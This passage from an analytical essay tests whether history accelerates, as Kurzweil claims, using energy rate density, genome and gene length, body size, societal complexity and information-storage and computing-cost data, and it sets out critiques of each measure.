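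This test cannot cover the earlier part of the curve. Many European authors before the nineteenth century thought the world was about 6,000 years old, so their lists contain no dinosaurs or early humans. To test that part, one group of biologists could write a rule for what counts as a milestone, and a second group could apply it to descriptions of events with the dates removed. The second group would still recognise many of the events and know roughly when they happened, so this would reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

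## Energy flow as a measure

One way to avoid the problem of selection is to measure something that does not depend on a list of events. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the Harvard astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) proposes measuring the flow of energy through a system relative to its mass. He argues that this quantity has risen from galaxies through stars, plants and animals to human societies, and that it tracks their complexity.

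### Power divided by mass

Ordered structures need a flow of energy to keep going: a star without fusion collapses, and an animal without food dies. But total energy is a poor gauge of complexity, because any star would then count as more complex than any flower. Chaisson therefore divides the energy that passes through a system each second by the system's mass, and calls the result energy rate density:

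energy rate density = power / mass

He gives it in ergs per second per gram. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, and 10,000 of his units make one watt per kilogram (W/kg). His figures for a human body at rest give the following:

1. An adult who lies still all day without eating uses about 1,680 kilocalories, or 7.0 million joules.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the body's power is about 81 watts.
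3. With a mass of 65 kilograms, that makes 1.25 W/kg, or 12,500 ergs per second per gram.

The Sun produces 3.84 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts from 1.99 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms, or about 0.0002 W/kg. A resting person therefore uses over 6,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the Sun gives off.

| System | Energy rate density (W/kg) | Origin (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 | 12 billion |
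| Sun | 0.0002 | 5 billion |
| Conifers and their relatives | 0.5 | 350 million |
| Mammals | 4 | 200 million |
| Human brain | 15 | Past few million |
| Modern society | 50 | Present |

People who disagree about the importance of mammals can still agree on how much energy a mammal uses, which gives energy flow an advantage over a list of milestones.

Chaisson calls the rise exponential, but he also describes it as slow in the physical phase, faster in the biological phase and fastest in the cultural phase, which would make it faster than exponential. He suspects the whole curve is a sum of S-curves. Unlike Kurzweil, he does not use the curve to predict a date, and he writes that "evolution is not a predictive science".

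### One representative for each date

Drawing the curve still takes some selection, because Chaisson has to choose a system to represent each date. His averages for plants and vertebrates, in order of appearance, go down as well as up:

| Group | Appeared (million years ago) | W/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and amphibians | 370–500 | 0.4 |
| Conifers and their relatives | 350 | 0.5 |
| Cold-blooded reptiles | 320 | 0.3 |
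| Mammals | 200 | 4 |
| Flowering plants | 125 | 0.7 |
| Birds in flight | 125 | 9 |
| Maize, sugar cane and similar plants | 30 | 2 |

The one large and lasting difference is between cold-blooded and warm-blooded animals, because keeping a body warm takes energy. The figure for birds is high partly because they are flying, while the other animals are at rest. Chaisson puts resting murres, a kind of seabird, at about 3 W/kg, less than the average mammal.

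Small animals also use more energy per gram than large ones. A mouse uses about 4 W/kg, three times as much as a resting human. Chaisson reports that among mammals the rate falls roughly as the 0.2 power of body mass, so a four-tonne elephant should use about an eleventh as much per gram as a 20-gram mouse. Exertion changes the rate even more, taking a horse from 0.8 W/kg at rest to about 50 W/kg at full effort, which equals Chaisson's figure for modern society.

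Chaisson replies that resting animals should be compared with other resting animals. He considers the effect of size minor because nearly all animals' scores fall within a factor of about 30 of one another, although their masses span eleven powers of ten. He adds that large animals have more specialised cells, which need less energy. But many biologists regard specialised cells as a sign of complexity, and here the animals with more of them score lower.

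He expects exceptions in any varied population and claims only a typical range for each kind of system. He also concedes that there is no strong link between energy rate density and evolution among individual animal species. The link appears only between major groups, such as reptiles and mammals. That may be enough for a rough ranking, but not for deciding whether one stage followed another sooner than expected.

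### A narrow band for all of life

In 2008 the physicist Anastassia Makarieva and colleagues compared resting metabolic rates per kilogram for about 3,000 species, from bacteria to elephants. The averages for the major groups all lay within a 30-fold range, from 0.3 to 9 W/kg. If the rate fell with body size across all of life as it does among mammals, the rates of the smallest and largest organisms would differ by a factor of thousands.

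Both bacteria, which are among the oldest forms of life, and mammals, which are among the more recent, fit into this band. If today's bacteria are a fair guide to ancient ones, energy use per gram has not risen steadily since life began. Nobody can measure the metabolism of a cell that lived three billion years ago, but Chaisson also uses living species to represent extinct ones.

Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, also found a problem with the low starting point of Chaisson's trend. He gives simple plant-like organisms about 0.09 W/kg, calculated by dividing the world's photosynthesis by the mass of its plants. Most of that mass is wood, which uses almost no energy. Makarieva and colleagues repeated the calculation for the ocean's drifting algae, which have no wood. These algae contain about 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon and take up about 100 billion tonnes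 a year, which works out at 10 W/kg. That is more than ten times Chaisson's figures for conifers and flowering plants, and the same as the paper's figure for the human brain.

The comparison is inexact because photosynthesis in growing algae differs from metabolism at rest. But direct measurements of single-celled organisms also show no sign that they use less energy per gram than larger plants and animals.

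Makarieva and colleagues accept that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones of the same size, and that this may have given them an advantage. But they argue that life works best at 1–10 W/kg, and that groups that evolve larger bodies tend to drop below this range. A new group that returns to it can then displace them. As evidence, they compare mainland lizards, which compete with mammals, with island lizards, which face less competition. A typical island population uses about fifteen times as much energy per square metre as a mainland one, and about as much as a typical mammal population. On this account, the step from reptiles to mammals was a return to an earlier level of energy use.

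Brains matter most for a history of information processing, and they use a lot of energy. *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015) puts their energy rate density at typically ten times that of the body. However, in Chaisson's 2014 figures, the human heart and digestive tract have rates similar to the brain's, and a mouse's brain uses 10 W/kg compared with 15 W/kg for a human's. Energy rate density therefore cannot distinguish thinking from pumping blood, or a species with language from one without it. It is also several times higher in an infant's brain than in an adult's, because growing a brain takes more energy than running one.

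### Which mass to count

The mistake about wood is one example of a wider difficulty in deciding what belongs to the system. For the Earth, Chaisson counts only the lower atmosphere and the top 30 metres of the ocean, which gives 0.0075 W/kg. Dividing the same sunlight by the mass of the whole planet would give a figure over 300,000 times smaller. He has a sound reason to leave out the Earth's interior, since sunlight does not pass through it, but someone has to make that choice before measuring anything.

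For society, he counts only the mass of the people and leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles, much as he would the tunnels of an ant colony. But most of the energy goes through engines, furnaces and power stations. Of the roughly 2,600 watts per person in his figures, only about 130 pass through the body as food.

In 2020 Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated the mass of everything people have built at 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing the 19 trillion watts in Chaisson's calculation by that mass gives about 0.02 W/kg, which is less than his lowest figure for plants. Makarieva and colleagues would object to counting buildings in a civilisation, which they compare to counting the wood in a plant. Chaisson, however, counts the wood but not the buildings, and both choices make the rise from plants to society steeper.

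For machines, Chaisson divides the energy flow by the machine's mass. The Daimler petrol engine of 1899 has a value of 22 W/kg, above that of the human brain. By the same method, a three-kilowatt electric kettle that weighs 2.5 kilograms when full reaches 1,200 W/kg, slightly more than his figure for the jet engines of the Second World War. He accepts that some machines are more complex than their makers but denies that this makes them more intelligent. Calling a machine more complex than its makers may be defensible for an airliner, but it is hard to defend for a kettle, which is just a heating element in a jug. A computer would also rank as less complex if engineers made it do the same work with less energy.

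### Energy use per person

Because Chaisson divides by the mass of people alone, his figures for societies are really energy use per person in another unit. He gives five levels:

| Society | Years ago | W/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Early hominids living on food alone | 3 million | 2.2 |
| Hunter-gatherers with fire | 300,000 | 4 |
| Farmers | 10,000 | 10 |
| Early industrial societies | 200 | 30 |
| World average | Present | 50 |

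Each level is about two to three times the one before, and the gaps shrink from 2.7 million years to 290,000, then 9,800, then 200. This pattern seems to support the claim, but it again relies on a list of great events, since the stages are the usual ones of a history textbook. The early figures are also estimates rather than measurements. The figure for farmers includes work by draught animals, which came into use thousands of years after the first crops. The industrial figure describes countries such as Britain and the United States at a time when most of the world still lived by farming.

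Statistics for the past two centuries are better. For the earlier years, the rough world averages below draw on reconstructions by the energy historian Vaclav Smil. The averages include firewood but leave out food and fodder.

| Year | Energy use per person (kilowatts) | Average growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.66 | – |
| 1900 | 0.84 | 0.2% |
| 1950 | 1.3 | 0.9% |
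| 1970 | 2.0 | 2.2% |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 2.6 | 0.5% |

Growth in energy use per person accelerated until about 1970, but has since been only about a quarter as fast as it was between 1950 and 1970. The doubling times alone don't show this slowdown. Energy use per person doubled between 1800 and 1950 and again by 2024, so the second doubling took about half as long as the first, as it would on a hyperbola, but more than half of that second increase had happened by 1970.

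Chaisson wrote in 2014 that energy use per person was still rising, but his own world averages come to about 2.7 kilowatts in 1970 and 2.6 in the early twenty-first century. His figure for 1970 is probably too high.

Energy use per person has fallen in several rich countries. In the United States it peaked in the 1970s at about 12 kilowatts and is now between 9 and 10. In Britain it has dropped by more than a third since the early 1970s. Part of the decline comes from more efficient engines, heating and power stations, and part from moving heavy industry, along with its energy use, to other countries.

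The Energy Institute reported in 2025 that the world's energy supply had grown by 2 per cent in 2024, to 592 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That is about 2.3 kilowatts per person. This figure is lower than the one in the table mainly because the institute counts wind, solar and hydroelectric power as the electricity they deliver, not as the larger amount of fuel that would be needed to generate the same electricity.

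Data centres use little of this energy. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Spread over the world's population, that is about 6 watts per person, less than a third of the power of a human brain and roughly a quarter of one per cent of all energy use. The agency expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, which would still be below one per cent of all energy use. Personal computers, the internet and modern AI all arrived during the decades of slow growth, so nobody could tell from the energy statistics alone that a new way of processing information had appeared.

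### Three levels and two gaps

Energy rate density separates lifeless matter from living things. Stars and galaxies mostly have less than 0.01 W/kg, while active living tissue has about 0.3 to 10 W/kg. Industrial society forms a third level, at several tens of W/kg, but only if one counts just the mass of people.

Of the five new media for information, only nucleic acids coincide with one of these steps, because they came with life. Nerve cells use a lot of energy, but so do drifting algae. Language and writing made no visible difference to energy flow. The industrial step came from burning coal and oil, well after printing and well before electronic computers.

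The first stars formed about 13.6 billion years ago, life appeared about 4 billion years ago, and the industrial rise began about 200 years ago. These three levels are separated by only two gaps, of about 9.6 and 4 billion years. The second gap is shorter, but if the lengths were random, this would happen half the time. Energy use gives firmer support for an acceleration within the industrial period, from 1800 to about 1970, though this was a single rise followed by a slowdown rather than a series of stages.

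## Complexity as a measure

Many authors think complexity has grown faster and faster. A direct measure of complexity would let researchers test this claim without a list of milestones. Chaisson uses energy flow as a stand-in for complexity.

A measure of complexity must not use dates. Modis and Korotayev both derive the growth of complexity from the gaps between milestones, so any list of events with shrinking gaps would show complexity accelerating, even a list of coronations.

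A usable measure of complexity must not depend on knowing when an organism or society existed. Dates are used only afterwards, to plot the results against time. Growth is steady if complexity doubles at regular intervals, and stepped if it jumps and then levels off. The claim that epochs arrive faster and faster is true only if the doublings take less and less time.

### Random noise and cream in coffee

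Computer scientists often measure the complexity of a string of digits by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short loop can print a million ones, but the results of a million coin tosses have no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints them has to contain the whole string. No general method can find the shortest program, but the size of the string after compression gives a rough estimate of its complexity.

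This measure is highest for pure randomness, so it would rank a string of random letters above a novel of the same length. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) looks for a measure that is low for both simple and random things. Its example is a cup of coffee with cream on top. The cup is easy to describe at first, when the cream sits above the coffee, and again once the two have mixed. In between, tendrils of cream run through the coffee, and describing the cup means specifying where they are. Entropy, a measure of disorder, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls.

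They measured this by blurring a picture of the cup and then estimating the length of its shortest description. Blurring removes the random positions of single particles but keeps the larger shapes. The result depends on the amount of blurring, although physics often provides a natural choice, since large features are easier to observe than small ones.

In the simulation of cream mixing into coffee, the blurred picture became complex only if the particles interacted, for example by blocking one another's way. If each particle moved independently, the cream still mixed and entropy still rose, but complexity never became large.

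Another measure of this type multiplies a system's entropy, *H*, by its distance from complete randomness, *D*. For a coin, *H* runs from 0 to 1, and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each side's probability and one half. A coin that always lands heads has an *H* of 0, and a fair coin has a *D* of 0, so both have zero complexity. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has an *H* of 0.47 and a *D* of 0.32, so its complexity is 0.15.

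*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to body shapes by comparing outlines of 839 living species with 15,389 computer-drawn shapes. The living species filled about 0.04 per cent of the range of possible shapes, and they mostly avoided the kind the researchers considered most complex, which combines dense lumps with thin, sparse branches. But a survey of living species cannot show whether complexity has grown. To study trends over billions of years, biologists use simpler quantities, such as the amount of useful DNA.

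### Functional genome size

The total amount of DNA is a poor guide to complexity, because some single-celled organisms have hundreds of times as much as humans. Much DNA consists of repeats and other sequences with no known function. *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (Sharov, 2006) therefore estimates the length of functional DNA that does not duplicate other DNA. The table gives the paper's five data points and the doubling times they imply.

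| Group | Age used (million years) | Functional DNA (million base pairs) | Doubling time since the previous group (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and archaea | 3,500 | 0.5 | – |
| Eukaryotic cells | 2,050 | 2.9 | 570 |
| Worms | 1,000 | 73 | 230 |
| Fish | 500 | 130 | 570 |
| Mammals | 125 | 480 | 200 |

Sharov fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these sizes, with an R² of 0.97. On this line, size grows 7.8-fold per billion years, or doubles every 340 million years. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) gives a doubling time of 376 million years for the same trend and compares it to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In both estimates, size grew exponentially at a steady rate.

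Sharov and Gordon also think growth may have been slightly faster than exponential, because genomes grew more slowly in bacteria and archaea than in eukaryotes. The doubling times in the table are inconclusive, because they go down, up and down again. They also depend heavily on the dates. If worms are 600 million years old, which is closer to current estimates for early animals, the four doubling times become about 570, 310, 110 and 200 million years. That looks more like acceleration, although the last doubling time is longer than the third.

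The choice of groups raises the same problem as a milestone list. All five lie on or near the line that leads to humans. Sharov wanted to follow the groups that had gained the most, so he left out plants, partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly than those of vertebrates. For the two oldest groups, he used the smallest genomes known today, which belong mostly to parasites. Parasites often lose genes that their hosts make unnecessary, so their genomes may be smaller than those of the first cells.

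The journal published the reviewers' objections alongside the paper. The biologist Eugene Koonin pointed out that bacteria and archaea were the only life for 1.5 to 2 billion years, yet they supply only one data point. He saw no evidence that their largest genomes grew during that time or afterwards. Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had used, called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data". He compared the analysis to using four of his own improving marathon times to predict when he would break the world record.

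Sharov then extended the line back to a single base pair, which is the step Adami objected to. The line reaches that point 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth, so Sharov suggested that life had arrived from another star system. Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2013), in *Life After Earth*, showed that errors in the dates make a fitted line too flat, which pushes the apparent start too far back. Assuming typical errors of 500 million years, they found that the true slope was about 14 per cent steeper and that the data were compatible with an origin on Earth. They reached the same conclusion in a peer-reviewed version, *Earth before life* (2014).

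If life did begin on Earth, though, genomes grew fastest at the start. Going from one base pair to 500,000 takes about 19 doublings. If that took 500 million years, each doubling lasted about 26 million years, compared with 340 million afterwards. Moody and colleagues dated the last common ancestor of all life to 4.2 billion years ago and estimated its genome at about 2.5 million base pairs. That is five times Sharov's figure for bacteria and archaea 700 million years later. On this evidence, genomes grew very quickly, then hardly at all for a long time, and then grew again in eukaryotes.

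*Eukaryotes evade information storage-replication rate trade-off with endosymbiont assistance* (2025) offers a reason for the long pause. A longer genome stores more information but takes longer to copy. In the paper's model, bacteria and archaea start copying at one point on their DNA, so a long genome slows their reproduction. Eukaryotes start at many points at once, and the paper suggests they can do this because mitochondria supply the energy. The same pressure from natural selection then keeps bacterial genomes short but lets eukaryotic genomes grow. This explanation is more consistent with a step than with a single exponential curve.

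Using more measures does not solve the problem of the early period. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (Juckett, 2026) fits steady exponential growth to seven features, including genome size, gene number, cell mass and the energy needed to build a cell. Together the fits point to an origin of life 8.6 billion years ago. Juckett assumes that the rate has been constant since before the first cell, and he calls the analysis speculative. Some of his plots use a laboratory-made bacterium with a minimal genome to represent life 3.5 to 4 billion years ago.

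### Gene length

*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) measured the average length of protein-coding genes in a much larger sample, almost 150 million genes from 33,627 genomes. In the paper's model, random changes such as duplications multiply a gene's length by a factor that averages slightly above 1, so the average length grows exponentially. The estimates start at 554 base pairs in the last common ancestor and imply a doubling about every 690 million years, about half as fast as Sharov's genomes.

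Proteins stopped growing much earlier. Three base pairs code for one amino acid, the building block of proteins, and in bacteria and archaea the average gene has about three times as many base pairs as its protein has amino acids. Once average gene length passes roughly 1,500 base pairs, proteins stay at about 500 amino acids, and almost all further growth is in DNA that does not code for protein. In the zebrafish, for example, the average gene has 31,084 base pairs and the average protein 538 amino acids, so about 95 per cent of the gene is non-coding. Some of this DNA helps cells regulate their genes or make several proteins from one gene. Muro and colleagues argue that this new kind of regulation made complex cells possible after longer proteins had become too hard to find by trial and error.

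*Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life* compared 2,326 species and also found only modest differences. The median protein has 242 amino acids in archaea, 270 in bacteria and 353 in eukaryotes.

Gene length therefore grew steadily while protein length levelled off, and neither accelerated. But the evidence for steady growth is weaker than the sample size suggests. Muro and colleagues dated each group by when its ancestors split from those of humans, and the fit to the growth curve has an R² of 0.79. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as humans have, so if genes had lengthened at the same rate in every lineage, all living species would now have genes of similar length. The method works only if growth slowed or stopped in the lineages that branched off early. Longer genes also don't always mean greater complexity. The typical non-coding stretch within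 a gene is about thirteen times as long in the axolotl, a salamander, as in humans.

### Two jumps in body size

Researchers can measure body size directly from fossils instead of inferring it from living species. In 2009 the palaeontologist Jonathan Payne and colleagues compiled the sizes of the largest known organisms from each geological period. Maximum volume had increased by about 16 orders of magnitude since the first fossils, and about three-quarters of those orders of magnitude came in two jumps. The largest organisms became roughly a million times larger around 1.9 billion years ago, after eukaryotic cells appeared, and roughly a million times larger again between 600 and 450 million years ago, after complex multicellular life appeared.

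The growth came in steps, with jumps about 1.6 and 2.9 billion years after the earliest fossils in the study, so the wait before the second was somewhat shorter than the wait before the first. No jump of comparable size has followed in the past 450 million years. Blue whales and giant sequoias are much larger than anything alive at the start of that period, but by less than a factor of a million.

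Payne and colleagues noted that both jumps occurred during or soon after a rise in atmospheric oxygen. Chaisson also links the jumps to oxygen but dates the earlier one to about 2.3 billion years ago. *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity were synchronous* links oxygen to a broader measure of complexity, which combines the number of cell types, the number of genes and genome size. It reconstructs this measure on an evolutionary tree of more than 137,000 species.

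Low oxygen could have delayed the evolution of large organisms for a long time. In an experiment described in *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, yeast that grows in clusters evolved for about 800 generations under different oxygen conditions. Larger clusters evolved readily with plenty of oxygen and also when the yeast could not use oxygen at all. A small amount of oxygen held them back, because it reached only the outer cells and gave small clusters an advantage.

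Under Kurzweil's law, the long waits would depend on how complex life had already become. If oxygen set the timing, they did not. Life still influenced the timing, since photosynthetic bacteria produced the oxygen, but geology also affected how quickly it built up.

### An upward push or a lower limit

Maximum complexity can rise even if evolution does not favour complexity. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life had to begin near the minimum complexity possible for a living thing. Lineages that changed at random could not become much simpler, so some became more complex. The maximum rose as life diversified, while most organisms remained bacteria.

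The palaeontologist Daniel McShea calls this a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages tend to become more complex throughout the range, even far above the minimum. In 1994 he proposed several ways to tell the two apart. If the minimum rises along with the maximum, the trend is probably driven. Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. In a passive trend, decreases should be about as common as increases among lineages away from the minimum. McShea had already compared the backbones of mammals in this way and found no general tendency towards greater complexity.

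Results differ for other groups. In 2008 Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues found that crustaceans had evolved more specialised sets of limbs in many separate lineages, which suggests a driven trend. In 2015 Noel Heim and colleagues measured over 17,000 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years. The average volume had grown 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum had shrunk by less than a factor of ten. They concluded that random drift could not explain this, mainly because classes of larger animals had produced more new genera.

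For the question of acceleration, the difference matters less than it may seem. Suppose that the logarithm of complexity in each lineage moves up or down at random, by a typical amount *s* in one unit of time. After *t* units, the highest of *N* independent lineages will have risen by about:

*s*√(2*t* ln *N*)

If the number of lineages, *N*, stays constant, the logarithm of the maximum complexity takes four times as long to rise twice as far, so growth slows down. If *N* grows exponentially, ln *N* is proportional to *t* and the logarithm of the maximum rises at a constant rate, which means steady exponential growth. A constant upward push has the same effect. For the growth rate to increase, the push or the size of the random steps must increase as life becomes more complex. Showing that evolution favours complexity is therefore not enough to support Kurzweil's law.

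### Societies in the Seshat databank

Seshat is a databank in which historians and archaeologists record features of past societies, such as population, levels of government and the use of writing. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics:

- population
- territory
- size of the largest settlement
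- levels of hierarchy
- government
- infrastructure
- writing and record-keeping
- kinds of texts
- money

The nine tend to rise together, and a single scale captured about three-quarters of the variation among societies. Turchin and colleagues calculated this scale without using dates, so it can serve as an independent measure. In many regions, complexity stayed level or changed slowly for long periods between sudden rises and falls.

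In 2020 Jaeweon Shin and colleagues looked at what changed as societies moved up this scale. Small societies mostly grew in population, territory and levels of hierarchy. Beyond what the researchers call the Scale Threshold, most of the change was in writing, texts and money. After societies passed an Information Threshold, they again changed mostly by growing in size. Societies followed different paths below the Information Threshold but became more alike beyond it. Shin and colleagues suggest that the thresholds help explain why societies in the Americas and Eurasia developed differently, and why some collapsed without an obvious outside cause.

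This is some of the best evidence that information processing can limit a society's growth and that better methods can lift the limit. Kurzweil's law depends on such links between one stage and the next. But the thresholds are levels of complexity rather than dates, and societies reached them at very different times or not at all. The study therefore supports the idea that development follows a typical order, but it doesn't support the idea that the time between stages gets shorter.

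The databank also largely ends before the industrial age, so it can't be used to compare writing with computers. Missing evidence is another problem. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a study that had used Seshat to date beliefs in moralising gods, after Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the study had treated missing evidence as evidence that the beliefs were absent. Societies without writing leave fewer records of everything else, which could make them look simpler than they were.

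### Modis's entropy argument

In his 2026 paper, Modis argues that the complexity of human society must eventually fall. He defines entropy as the information a system contains and complexity as its capacity to take in more. Complexity is then the rate at which entropy changes:

*C* ≈ d*S*/d*t*

If entropy follows an S-curve towards a maximum, its rate of change rises until the midpoint and then falls. Modis illustrates this with cream in coffee and with a die that wears down over centuries. As its corners become rounded, the die can land in new ways and is harder to predict, but once it is a perfect sphere, every throw looks the same.

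He concedes that the relation "cannot be rigorously generalized in all cases", and it fails in his own coffee example. If cream and coffee mix by diffusion alone, the width of the mixed layer grows roughly with the square root of time, so entropy rises fastest at the beginning. The formula would put peak complexity at that moment, when the cup is still easy to describe. The simulation by Aaronson and colleagues is another counterexample, since independent particles raise entropy without ever producing much complexity.

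The S-curve is also an assumption. A closed system approaches maximum entropy, but the Earth is not closed, because it receives sunlight and gives off heat. The universe as a whole may be closed, but Aaronson and colleagues put its final, uniform state about 10<sup>100</sup> years away. A decline on that timescale has no bearing on whether society will become simpler this century.

Modis again uses the gaps between milestones as evidence, this time from a list of fourteen. His calculation includes no measure of entropy. He also plots complexity against milestone number instead of time, although his formula describes a rate of change over time. A curve that is S-shaped against milestone number may not be S-shaped against time.

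The fit has an R² of 0.98, but on a linear scale the first eight values are each at most about 3 per cent of the highest. The result therefore depends mainly on the last five values, and the curve has three adjustable constants. Even so, the curve implies a gap of about 74 years after modern physics, while the list gives 46.

The list itself contains no decline. Its last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and none of the twelve gaps before the last is shorter than the one that follows it. The fitted curve peaks at milestone 13.71, but the last data point is number 13, so the entire fall lies beyond the data. Modis also observes that world population growth, which peaked in 1997 in his fit, follows a similar bell curve 23 to 25 years ahead of the complexity curve. But the falling half of the complexity curve is his own extrapolation.

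## Information storage and computing power as a measure

Kurzweil's epochs are stages of information processing, so the most direct measures of his claim are how much information a medium can store and how fast it can process that information. Both have standard units. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, and eight bits make a byte. Steady exponential growth does not shorten the time between stages, so growth in storage and computing power supports his claim only if the growth rate has risen.

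### Bytes in cells, brains, books and disks

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, measured the information stored in DNA and in digital devices using the same unit. Each position in a strand of DNA holds one of four chemical letters, or two bits of information, so four positions make a byte. The table gives their estimates and two others, for books and for storage in 2007.

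| Store of information | Bytes | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| All DNA on Earth | 1.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> | Every copy in every cell |
| Digital devices, 2014 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | An extrapolation from earlier data |
| Storage devices of all kinds, 2007 | 2.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Capacity, after compression |
| Genomes of 7.2 billion people | 1.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | One copy per person |
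| All different books | About 10<sup>14</sup> | The text of one copy of each |
| One human brain | About 10<sup>12</sup> | Estimated capacity |

Hilbert and López (2011) obtained the 2007 figure in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* by adding up the capacity of paper, film, tape, disks and other media. The figure for books is a rougher estimate, based on Google's 2010 count of about 130 million different books and an allowance of a million characters for each. Hanna Landenmark and colleagues estimated the DNA figure in 2015, with a margin of error of about two-thirds in either direction.

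Gillings and colleagues calculated that digital storage would match all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30 to 38 per cent a year. It would take that long at 38 per cent, but about 135 years at 30 per cent and about 170 at the 23 per cent that Hilbert and López found for storage of all kinds between 1986 and 2007. The starting point is also uncertain, because storage would need to have grown by 50 per cent a year to get from the 2007 figure to the 2014 one.

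The extrapolation also assumes far denser storage. A 30-terabyte hard disk weighs about 700 grams, so the disks needed to store the information in all DNA would have a total mass of about four times the Moon's.

### Why the media do not fit on one axis

The figures in the table share a unit but measure different things. The total for all DNA includes every copy, and almost every cell in a body has a copy of the same genome. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2011), Hilbert and López put the DNA of one adult at about 10<sup>23</sup> bits, apparently counting every cell. That is about 40 times as much as all the world's storage devices held in 2007, but one copy of the genome has only about 10<sup>10</sup> bits and fits on a memory stick. Gillings and colleagues write that digital storage vastly exceeds the DNA of a human adult, but with their own figure for 2014 this is true only if the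 genome is counted once.

Nobody knows how many bytes a brain can store. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, can hold about 4.7 bits. With the 100 trillion connections Kurzweil assumed, a brain could store 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, about sixty times the figure in the table. The text of all the world's books would fill about 130 brains by the table's figure but only two by this estimate.

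Processing speeds are even harder to compare, because there is no agreed way to convert a nerve signal into an instruction, or either into the copying of a letter of DNA. The world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> instructions per second in 2007, while Gillings and colleagues cite estimates of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> synaptic operations per second for one brain. If one instruction counted as one synaptic operation, all those computers together would have equalled between 64 and 6,400 brains. Gillings and colleagues conclude that artificial processing has matched the rates at which living things process information. However, the world had 6.7 billion human brains in 2007, and even by the lowest estimate their combined rate was about a million times that of the computers.

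*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) compares a third quantity, the number of bits sent from one place to another per second. It puts the biosphere's rate at about 10<sup>24</sup> bits per second, roughly a billion times that of technology, and finds that technology could catch up in about 90 years if its rate kept growing exponentially. These order-of-magnitude estimates depend on what counts as a message between organisms.

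A count of bytes also leaves out much of what made a new medium important. Writing belongs on almost any list of epochs, but the text of every book would fit on a few hard disks, so size alone would not identify writing as a new stage. It mattered because records outlast their authors and can travel without them.

These problems affect comparisons between media much more than comparisons over time within one medium. If researchers count disks the same way every year, they can measure how fast capacity grows, even if nobody can say how a disk compares with a brain.

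### The world's capacity since 1986

Hilbert and López measured growth between 1986 and 2007. The doubling times in the table follow from their growth rates.

| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 years |

*Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) measures storage and computing by the maximum that the installed devices could handle, but communication by the bits that people actually sent. Its figures therefore include empty disk space but not unused telephone capacity.

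The totals for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007 show roughly whether growth sped up, which the averages do not. Storage grew by about 29 per cent a year in the first seven years, 19 per cent in the next seven and 27 per cent in the last seven. Computing power grew by about 47, 82 and 56 per cent a year over the same periods. (These rates average slightly more than the published ones.) Neither series accelerated throughout, even though digital media replaced analogue media during this time. The digital share of stored information rose from less than 1 per cent in the mid-1980s to 94 per cent in 2007.

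Gillings and colleagues use that replacement as the last step in a series of mostly shrinking intervals. They give a billion years from DNA to eukaryotic cells, about two billion more to animals with nervous systems, 500 million to language, 100,000 to writing and 4,500 to printing, followed by less than 30 years for the digitisation of the world's stored information. The second interval is longer than the first. The last one measures how long an invention took to spread, while the others measure how long it took for something new to appear. By that measure, the interval from printing to the first electronic computers would be about 500 years.

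### Computing since 1850

Longer records exist for the speed and price of calculation. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles data on 253 devices, from the abacus to the supercomputer. It measures their speed relative to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. By 2006, machines were about two trillion times as fast as that person, and a calculation cost about a seven-trillionth of its inflation-adjusted 1850 price.

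Nearly all of this improvement came after the Second World War. The statistical break falls in 1944, though the data are also consistent with a break in a nearby year. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates into the time it took the price of computing to halve. His rates are logarithmic, so a price that halves every year is listed as falling by 69 per cent a year.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Time to halve |
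|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

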